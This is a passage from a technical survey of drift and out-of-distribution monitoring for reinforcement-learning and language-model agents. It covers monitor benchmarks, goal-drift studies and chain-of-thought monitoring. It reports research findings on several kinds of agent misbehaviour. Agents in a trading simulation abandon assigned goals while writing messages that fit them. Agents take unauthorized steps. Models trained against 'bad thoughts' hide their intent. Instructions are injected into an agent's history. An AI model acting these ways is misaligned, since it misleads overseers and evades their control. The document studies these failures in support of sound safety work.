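The lemma also explains why the maze agent loses so little when it goes down instead of right at the start, although nearly all its paths change. Going down has an advantage of only about −0.006. The agent visits the starting square about 1.2 times per episode, after discounting, so the loss is about 0.007, or 1.5% of the return. If the delivery robot's two routes are equally good, even a complete switch from one to the other does not reduce its return, because every choice between them has an advantage of zero.

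A small policy change can also cause much larger drift in the states the agent visits. According to a bound in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022), if the action probabilities of two policies differ by 0.05 on average and γ is 0.9, up to 45% of the discounted visits can move to other states. The size of a drift score is therefore not a reliable measure of how much harm the drift causes.

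A positive average advantage means the drift is beneficial. This can't happen if the reference policy is optimal, because then no action has a positive advantage.

The lemma is harder to use in practice. The advantage always averages to zero over the reference policy's own actions, so the operator needs states and actions from the new policy. They also need to know the value of those actions, and the reference data may contain no examples of them. With enough new episodes, it is easier to use a reward test to compare the returns directly. The lemma is then mainly useful for identifying which states account for the loss.

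### The cost of changed transitions

If the environment has changed but the policy has not, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives an exact version, which depends on the value of the states the agent now reaches. At square (1,1) of the maze, the next square is worth 0.637 on average. If the probability of a successful move falls from 0.8 to 0.6, this average falls to 0.624, a loss of about 0.012 per visit after discounting. The loss is small because the squares the agent slips to are worth nearly as much as the one it was aiming for. Over the whole maze, the expected return falls from 0.46 to about 0.36.

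An operator who doesn't know these values can use a bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). Let δ be the distance between the old and new Markov chains, measured as in the test by Wolfer and Kontorovich at the state where the chains differ most. If the rewards have not changed, the original lemma limits the change in return to

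γδ / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr prove a tighter limit:

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

For the slipperier floor, δ is 0.2. With γ at 0.9, the original limit on the loss is 18, although no return can exceed 10. The proof of the original lemma adds a new error of the same size at every step, so the total soon exceeds a probability of 1. The tighter limit is 6.4, still far above the actual loss of 0.10 in the maze. The loss can reach 6.4 only if a slip takes the agent from a place with a reward of 1 at every step to one with no reward and no way out, whereas in the maze the agent can recover from a slip.

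The bounds are more useful for small changes. If δ is 0.001, both limits are about 0.09, less than 1% of the highest possible return, so the operator can rule out serious harm to the return. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the differences over the state-action pairs the agent visits, so changes to pairs it never visits don't count.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

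*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore changes that don't substantially reduce performance, because they don't require anyone to intervene. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops such a monitor for prediction models. It raises an alarm only if there is strong evidence that the average loss since deployment exceeds the normal loss by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

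Checking the true outcome of every case takes a lot of work, so their monitor combines many automatic judgements with a few verified ones. The same method could work for the delivery robot. Suppose an automatic judge marks 8% of unverified deliveries as failed. In a separate sample checked by people, 12% of deliveries failed, but the judge marked only 9% as failed. The corrected estimate for the unverified deliveries is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

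Zhang and colleagues' monitor can limit the probability of a false alarm even if the automatic judge is poor. However, it averages over the entire time since deployment, so it is slow to detect late changes. Suppose the failure rate is 5% for 1,000 rounds and then jumps to 15%, with a tolerance of three percentage points. Even without sampling error, the average takes about 430 more rounds to pass 8%.

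*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses cases where true outcomes are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues object that methods using no verified outcomes need hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model.

### When there is no alarm

If no alarm sounds, either the behaviour still resembles the reference or the monitor lacks the power to detect the difference. Neither case implies that the behaviour is good. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, a car that learned to stop on the slip road earned a high reward from the start. If its operator had recorded that behaviour as the reference, a drift monitor would have raised no alarm in any later episode in which the car failed to merge.

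A reference from another source can reveal some of these faults. Munn and colleagues can set RAPT's thresholds with data from a simulator or from a short run of the real robot. With simulator data, the monitor can detect constant differences between the robot and the simulator, which would count as normal if the data came from the robot. But a policy that exploits a flaw in its reward function may do so in the simulator too, so this comparison might not reveal the problem.

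The operator therefore has to check task outcomes without relying on the reward. For the car, this means counting how many passengers reach their destination. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that compares an agent with an independent planner. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, and the planner searches for a safe solution to each task in a simulator. AIProbe attributes an agent's failure to the agent if the planner succeeds at the same task, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

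This comparison can detect an agent that walks into lava because its reward function doesn't penalise lava enough, even if the agent has always done so. The planner does not use the agent's reward function, and it only has to find a working solution, not the best one. The method still requires a simulator, and its formal model assumes deterministic transitions. The planner also searches only to a limited depth, so the method may miss a solution and wrongly attribute the problem to the environment.

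Safety constraints, such as a maximum speed or a forbidden area, need their own check at every step. The limits have to come from the task's requirements, because a robot that was always too fast will pass if the operator sets them from the reference data. A clean record is limited evidence that the robot is safe, because a rare violation may not appear even in hundreds of episodes.

People should also review a random sample of episodes, including ones that caused no alarm, before accepting the reference. If 2% of episodes contain harmful behaviour, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewers still have to recognise the harm, which is easier if they can see what happened to the passengers or parcels as well as the agent's log.

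## Language-model agents with many acceptable paths

The maze agent chooses among four moves on 25 squares, but a language-model agent chooses text. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the commands it writes, such as to query a database or send an email, and adds the results to the text. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. The state is the whole text so far, including the instructions, the agent's earlier messages and the results of its commands. The policy is the probability of each possible continuation.

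A single reference path is of little use for a language-model agent, because tasks differ between runs and even one task usually has several correct sequences of tool calls. The agent's state includes the whole text, so the same state almost never recurs and an operator can't count what normally follows it. An edit distance between runs would treat nearly every step as a replacement unless someone first decided which texts mean the same thing.

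### Leaving every acceptable path

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* replaces the single path with a set of every correct way to do the task. Each step consists of reads, which leave the outside world unchanged, and writes, which change it. Two runs are equivalent if they differ only in the order of independent reads, or if they reach the same final result through different tool calls. Drift begins at the first step where the agent's actions so far no longer match any run in the set.

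Suppose the task is to email Ana the total of the March and April invoices. The agent can read the invoices in either order, but it has to read both before it sends the email. If these two orders are the whole set, four possible runs look like this:

| Run | References still matching after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Drift begins | Edits from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read March, read April, email Ana | 1, 1, 1 | Never | 0 |
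| Read April, read March, email Ana | 1, 1, 1 | Never | 2 |
| Read March, email Ana, read April | 1, 0, 0 | Step 2 | 2 |
| Read March, read April, email Ben | 1, 1, 0 | Step 3 | 1 |

If the first run were the only reference, the second run would look as bad as the third and worse than the fourth, even though the second is correct and the fourth sends the total to the wrong person.

The paper's formula for the onset is less strict than its verbal definition. In the third run, steps 1 and 2 both satisfy the formula, because each valid order differs from the run somewhere after the start. Step 2 is the sensible answer, because that is where the run stops matching the last remaining reference.

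Listing every acceptable path is rarely practical. Six invoices can be handled in 720 different orders, and an agent that reads one of them twice can still be doing the task correctly.

### Recovery from a known onset

Even in its own experiments, the paper has a small language model judge single steps rather than listing the acceptable runs. The model receives the task, the suspected onset of drift and the text of one step, and decides whether that step serves the task. It works backwards from the suspected onset until it finds several acceptable steps in a row. If the agent has only read data since the drift began, the system returns it to the step before the drift and lets it continue. If the agent has written anything, a person takes over.

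The experiments used 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps for email, payments and music. The researchers caused the drift by inserting an instruction for a different task into the agent's message history. In different versions, the instruction either appeared once or stayed in the environment, for example in a mailbox that the agent would read again. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o as the agent.

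| | Instruction appears once | Instruction remains |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3% | 42.5% |
| Drift without recovery | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by a trained model with 2 billion parameters | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% | 45.0% |

The small model restored most of the lost performance, but the recovery models differed by only two to four tasks. When the agent was the weaker GPT-4o mini and an instruction remained in place, the small model restored performance to only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without drift.

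These results don't measure how well drift can be detected, because the method takes the suspected onset from a separate detector. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a simple rule that always returns the agent to the step before the suspected onset, which would have been useful.

### Correct runs and usual runs

The undisturbed GPT-4o agent failed more than half of its tasks. By the paper's definition, those failed runs also drifted, unless their only fault was stopping too early. A monitor that compared them with the agent's past behaviour would find nothing unusual, as with the car that had always stopped on the slip road.

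Conversely, behaviour can drift from the record while every run stays correct, as when an update makes the invoice agent read April first after it has always read March first. Using past behaviour as the reference requires only a record of it, whereas using correctness requires someone to know what the task allows.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same runs. The monitor based on past behaviour learns from healthy runs to predict features of the next step, such as the content of the text and the tool the agent calls. It adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM and sets its threshold from the highest sums in other healthy runs. The correctness checks recalculate the agent's reported total from the tool results it received and verify that it made every required call.

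| | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor based on past behaviour | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Checks of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the results on these runs favour the checks. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, though the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. These tasks have a total to recalculate, but the operator would need another way to judge whether a summary of a long report is good.

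The monitor needs less knowledge of the task, but someone still has to sort the healthy runs from the failed ones. It also has to be calibrated on a record from the agent it monitors. When Dubey calibrated it on the language model Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and rose to 0.885 after recalibration on Llama 3.1.

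### Goal drift in a trading simulation

A monitor can also measure one aspect of a run, such as how closely the agent keeps to an assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed the agents either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Different stocks suited each goal, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails in favour of the other goal, none of which ordered them to switch.

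The score compares the agent with itself. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that it invests in suitable stocks without any pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure, then

goal drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

If 80% of an agent's investments are suitable without pressure and 60% are suitable under pressure, its score is 0.2, the difference between the two. The 20% that were already unsuitable without pressure don't add to the score, so the reference behaviour need not be perfect.

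Arike and colleagues calculated the score for each of 20 random seeds and then averaged the scores. Because negative differences count as zero, chance alone pushes the average above zero. If nothing had changed and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

The observed drift was far larger than that. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 simulated quarters. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agents were simply told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were simply told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

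In a second experiment, the agents had instructions to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying suitable stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a monitor that tracked only purchases would have missed part of the drift.

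Length alone does not seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most scores fell substantially. They suspect that the agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Its score does not use a baseline run, and when the whole budget is invested, the score is the share of the portfolio in unsuitable stocks. With a strongly worded instruction and the original kind of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 quarters.

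The result changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

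Most models recovered from the same kind of handover in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to sort a queue of patients. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier. Inherited drift therefore depends on the setting as well as the model.

The history an agent inherits is a starting condition, like the delivery robot's dock. If agents take over each other's work in service, the reference should include runs that begin that way.

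The trading experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes newer ones, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and looks for the first step at which an agent exceeds its authorization. Three language models judged 600 runs with such a violation. By majority vote, they classified the first violation in 85.4% of them as a step that advanced the task, with no sign of an ordinary error. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and the judges agreed little better than chance on a related question about the reasons for failure. If the classification is roughly right, checking only the final result could miss many violations, because an unauthorized step can still lead to a correct result. The set of acceptable runs would have to explicitly exclude runs with unauthorized steps.

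A short test before deployment may miss drift that appears later in a run. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents broke their instructions more often as a run went on, particularly under pressure. They were more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported these values.

### What written reasoning adds

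Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons. The approval rate would not reveal the change, but the written reasons might. The proposed monitor converts the reasoning from each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages these lists over a set of validation runs to get a reference called the Golden Path. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this reference and the average of recent runs, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction.

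The threshold has to account for the size of both groups of runs. Narayanan and Nagaraj use 500 validation runs and 100 recent ones for the riskiest agents. If the operator sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the validation set, each average comes from 250 runs and the expected score is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In service, it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 1.5 times as high even if the agent has not changed. In their simulation, about 90% of unchanged agents in this group exceeded a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Drawing random groups of 500 and 100 instead corrected the problem. But the simulation used artificial lists of numbers, so it does not show how well the method works on a real agent's reasoning.

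Written reasoning is only a proxy for whatever produces the action. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite evidence that models can be influenced by information they never mention in their reasoning, so they treat a large shift as grounds for review but do not take the absence of one as a guarantee that the agent is unchanged. Training can also weaken the signal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent.

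The trading experiments show that agents' statements can help detect drift but are not enough on their own. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs, in line with their drift scores. But in the later experiments, agents often wrote messages that fitted the assigned goal while their portfolios drifted. Menon and colleagues attribute some of this to an ambiguous instruction, since a clearer one helped certain models. A monitor that read only the messages would have missed this drift, so it should also check the purchases.

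### False alarms outside the laboratory

No 2026 publication seems to report a measured false alarm rate for monitoring the trajectories of deployed language-model agents. The closest account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a monitor for a model that works for long periods inside the company. The monitor reviews the whole trajectory because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would not allow. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

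OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it does not report the number of these interruptions.

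*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a deployed drift detector that raised false alarms when automatic system messages contained certain technical words. Filtering these messages reduced false alarms by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions. This estimate does not give a false alarm rate without the number of sessions and the original number of alarms.

The measured rates come from test tasks and recorded conversations. Besides the 17% in the comparison with correctness checks, Dubey found false alarms in 36% of healthy runs when a higher temperature made the model's choices more random, although the monitor had already been recalibrated on runs at that temperature. In another set of runs at the same temperature, the rate was 16%.

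*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for false successes, which are runs where an agent claims success but has failed. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

A strict limit on false alarms can leave a monitor with almost no power to detect real changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set the thresholds of several drift detectors for a 5% false alarm rate, using shuffled sequences of sessions. The best detector caught only 6.7% of real changes, hardly more than the 5% that random alarms would catch. In a second experiment, the dialogues meant to represent normal operation deteriorated on their own. For one measure, most detector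 settings then had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

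## Testing the monitor

An operator can't measure how many changes a monitor detects in service, because nobody knows for certain when a change began or whether one occurred. Researchers therefore test monitors on changes they cause themselves.

### The standard experiment

The basic design has five steps:

1. Train a policy and freeze it.
2. Record normal runs. Use some to fit the detector and others to set its alarm threshold.
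3. Start new runs and introduce a known change at a known time.
4. Count how many changes the monitor detects, and measure the delay for each.
5. Apply the same monitor to further unchanged runs and count the false alarms.

The unchanged runs in the last step must be new, because the researchers chose the threshold to suit the earlier ones. They also need many of these runs. If 20 unchanged runs cause no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% per run (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 runs without an alarm.

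The test should also use the same number of reference episodes as the operator will have. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, tests a monitor that learns the normal range of many simple statistics from 20 episodes. The monitor missed 3% of 295 failures in the video game Seaquest, 12% of 34 failures in Kangaroo, and none of 46 failures in a task that adjusts the capacity of a computing service. Using fewer reference episodes mainly increased false alarms, so a test that counted only missed failures would have made a smaller reference set look nearly as good.

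### Four measures

Suppose a detector gives scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 to four normal steps. A change then begins, and the next three steps score 3, 6 and 8.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Probability that a random changed step scores higher than a random normal one | 10 of 12 pairs, or 0.83 |
| AUPRC | Average share of flagged steps that are truly changed, as the threshold falls far enough to catch each changed step in turn | (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.87 |
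| False-positive rate at a threshold | Share of normal steps that the threshold flags | 50% at a threshold of 3, which catches every changed step |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the change to the first alarm | One step at a threshold of 5.5 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarise performance across all thresholds. Only AUPRC depends on how common changed steps are. If the test had ten times as many normal steps with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.71. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of changed steps in the test.

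### A high AUROC and ten false alarms

Suppose a detector scores every changed step above 99% of normal steps. The other 1% of normal steps are brief sensor glitches that score higher than any changed step. The AUROC is high, at 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a changed step also flags every glitch, so an unchanged episode of 1,000 steps causes about ten false alarms. If the glitches are independent, only about one unchanged episode in 23,000 passes without an alarm.

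Another detector with the same AUROC could be useful. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the change, the operator can raise the threshold until only 5% of healthy 1,000-step episodes cause an alarm. The detector still catches about 28% of changed steps at that threshold, so if the steps are independent, it detects a lasting change after about four steps on average. AUROC can't distinguish these two detectors because it doesn't show whether the few wrongly ranked pairs come from a small group of healthy steps with very high scores.

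### The first benchmarks

Researchers usually call this field out-of-distribution detection, meaning detection of conditions unlike those in training. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares three ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty, using simple control tasks with altered physical parameters and visual tasks with corrupted images. Ensembles of networks worked best.

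Danesh and Fern built a larger benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. They trained one good policy for each of seven simulated environments and recorded 10,000 normal trajectories per environment. For each of eight anomalies, they recorded another 1,000 trajectories in which the anomaly began at a random time and the policy kept running. They avoided anomalies that made the agent fall or crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect and the aim is to raise an alarm before it happens.

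Danesh and Fern tested four prediction models, using CUSUM to turn prediction errors into alarms. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics, depending on the environment. The average delay was five to eight steps. However, the monitors raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, and Danesh and Fern write that practical use would require false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

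The short detection delays are hard to interpret because false alarms were so common. In CartPole, the monitor raised them on an average of 18% of normal steps. If alarms were raised at random at that rate, the first would come about 5.6 steps after a change on average. The measured averages were 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 6.8 for changed dynamics. Real false alarms may come in bursts, which would make detection by chance slower, but a comparison with random alarms would have been useful.

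For sensor faults in LunarLander, the best model had a perfect AUROC but still raised false alarms on 7% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern calculated AUROC separately for each trajectory, so a perfect average means only that some threshold would separate normal from anomalous scores within each one. That threshold could differ between trajectories, whereas CUSUM used the same settings throughout.

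### Disturbances that are correlated in time

A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in one image after another. Nasvytis and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier benchmarks neglected such disturbances, because they used either independent noise or constant changes such as altered gravity.

In the tests, noise is present from the start of each episode, and the policy has trained with it. At a random time the noise becomes correlated, so that each value depends on the previous value or on the one before that. Its size stays the same. For example, suppose a sensor error is always +1 or −1. At first each sign is random, and later the sign tends to persist. Each error still looks normal on its own, but ten in a row with the same sign had a probability of only 0.2% before the change.

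The researchers compared the ensemble dynamics model, PEDM, with their own detector, DEXTER. PEDM scores one prediction at a time, whereas DEXTER calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten observations. The table shows the average AUROC in three kinds of test. The averages for DEXTER were calculated from the published results.

| Where the noise appears | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| In a signal that consists only of noise | 0.51 | 0.86 |
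| In the agent's observations | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| In the state of the environment | 0.57 | 0.70 |

PEDM performed close to chance in most of these tests, although it had been the strongest detector on earlier benchmarks. DEXTER was much better on average, but it also failed in some cases. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56 when each noise value in the state depended on the previous one.

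With severe constant changes in CartPole, the ranking reversed. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 and, with CUSUM, raised an alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.55 to 0.71, and it took at least 50 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. They set DEXTER's alarm threshold so that 1% of healthy validation episodes would exceed it, but their main results include only AUROC and detection time, which don't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% on new episodes.

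*DEEDEE* later replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the last ten observations and the similarity between the latest observation and the others. Training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. In the difficult Reacher tests, the AUROC rose to between 0.70 and 0.87. The evaluation used 100 test episodes and reported AUROC, but not delays or false alarm rates. *DEEDEE* also claims that its detector beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but its own results show that PEDM scored higher in Reacher with strong noise (0.87 versus 0.82).

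### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues designed *OOD-RL-Bench* to compare detectors under the same conditions. Their LunarLander agent receives eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The same frozen policy controls the spacecraft in every run.

The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then tested nine kinds of fault with 20 runs each, always starting the fault at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it.

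Five of the faults are edits to stored runs: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all the readings (called a regime switch), and delayed readings. Because the clean and faulty records come from the same flight, any difference in their scores must come from the edit.

The other four faults happen while the spacecraft is flying. One is a stuck actuator, and the other three exaggerate the spacecraft's movements, one suddenly, one gradually, and one only when the policy commands the main engine. These faults need live runs because they change where the spacecraft goes, which changes what the policy observes and does next. For example, if the left engine jams on, the spacecraft tilts and the policy fires the right engine to correct it. If a stored run were instead edited so that its action column read "left engine" throughout, the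 recorded flight would still be that of a spacecraft with working engines. A detector might then respond to the mismatch between the actions and the flight, which a real jam would not produce.

The same argument applies to the sensor faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the policy receives correct readings and only the detector receives the corrupted ones. This is realistic if the fault is in the logging system. If the sensor itself failed, the policy would also respond to the wrong readings, as the maze agent with the faulty position sensor does. Danesh and Fern sent the corrupted readings to the policy for this reason. A real sensor delay could make the spacecraft overcorrect and sway, so it might be easier to detect than the delay in the stored runs.

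### Scores that rise in every episode

Scores can rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. For example, descending and touching down may produce different scores. An AUROC that compares the scores after a fault begins with the scores before it may therefore reflect this rise as well as the fault. In the made-up runs below, the score rises steadily, and a fault adds 0.5 from step 3 onwards.

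| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Run with a fault | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

In the faulty run, every score from step 3 onwards is higher than both earlier scores, so the AUROC is 1. But the same calculation also gives 1 on the unchanged run, where there is nothing to detect.

Mittag and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the scores after the fault begins with scores from the same time steps of a clean run that started identically. In the example, the faulty score is higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, so this matched-time AUROC is only 0.625.

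This problem strongly affected one of the eight detectors, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge. When the researchers treated the later part of clean runs as if a fault had begun, this detector's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 for five others. In runs with real faults, matching the time steps lowered its average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, but lowered PEDM's only from 0.94 to 0.87.

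The matched-time AUROC can also underestimate what a monitor could achieve, because it pools scores from different steps. In the example, a monitor that subtracted the usual score for each step would detect the fault immediately. This would be harder with a live fault, because the faulty spacecraft soon reaches different states from the clean one. An operator couldn't use the matched-time comparison itself as a monitor, because they have no clean copy of the current run.

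### What was easy and what stayed hard

The next table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. The false-positive column gives the share of clean steps that would cause an alarm if the threshold were low enough to flag 95% of the steps after a fault. The delay uses each detector's own threshold and counts a run without an alarm as 334 steps.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False positives | Delay in steps |
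|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the current readings | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement among predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Errors in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal mean | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
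| Trajectory divergence | Speed at which nearby paths separate | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked the steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm because its threshold was so strict. The time-series detector ranked them almost as well and raised an alarm more than five times as fast. These delays are hard to compare because the published false-positive rates were not measured at the thresholds that produced them. For the fault that depends on the main engine, CUSUM had the shortest delay, 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms may have had little to do with the fault.

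The averages also hide large differences between faults. Below are the results of whichever detector had the highest AUROC for each one.

| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Stored run | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Stored run | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Stored run | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
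| Regime switch | Stored run | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Stored run | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Live run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Sudden larger movements | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger movements, main engine only | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradually larger movements | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

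Four of the five faults in stored runs were almost perfectly detectable, the exception being delayed readings. Each delayed reading is a normal reading from up to ten steps earlier, so a detector has to check whether it fits the action and the next state. When only the main engine's effect changed, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. The stuck actuator was easier to detect because it carried the spacecraft into unusual states, but Mittag and colleagues caution that a high score from the density detector does not show that the actuator is the cause.

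Even with an AUROC of 0.927, the monitor raised false alarms on 17% of clean steps, which would be about 57 false alarms in 334 clean steps. An operator could use a stricter threshold, because one correct alarm is enough to detect a lasting fault and the monitor doesn't need to flag 95% of the faulty steps. The table doesn't show how many false alarms would remain at a stricter threshold.

The faults were also large. The AUROC of 0.927 was measured at a severity of 0.8, which makes each step's movement 2.2 times its normal size. Mittag and colleagues repeated this test at lower severities. With movements only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, and the false-positive rate rose to 70%.

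All the results come from one environment and one trained policy, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a general ranking of detectors. They chose the best detector for each fault using the same 20 runs that measured its performance, so the highest scores are somewhat optimistic, especially where several detectors scored closely. An operator can avoid this bias by choosing a detector with one set of runs and measuring its performance with another.

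### Reference policies of different quality

These benchmarks all use policies that perform reasonably well. To find out how much the quality of the reference policy matters, researchers would have to vary it deliberately:

1. Save copies of a policy from early training through to convergence, and freeze each copy.
2. Record the same number of reference episodes with each copy, and set each threshold for the same false alarm rate.
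3. Introduce the same changes for every copy.
4. Compare power, delay and false alarms on new runs.

No published study seems to have done all of this. If the argument about fixed policies is correct, the false alarm rate should stay on target for every copy. Power could rise or fall as the policy improves. For example, suppose the delivery robot's long route is the better one, and training raises the share of long-route episodes from 60% to 75% and then to 90%. A blockage on either route would force the robot onto the other in 20% of its attempts to use the blocked one. The table shows the approximate power of a 5% test with 100 new episodes and a very large reference.

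| Copy of the policy | Long-route share | Power, long route blocked | Power, short route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 68% | 37% |
| Middle | 75% | 91% | 19% |
| Converged | 90% | over 99% | 8% |

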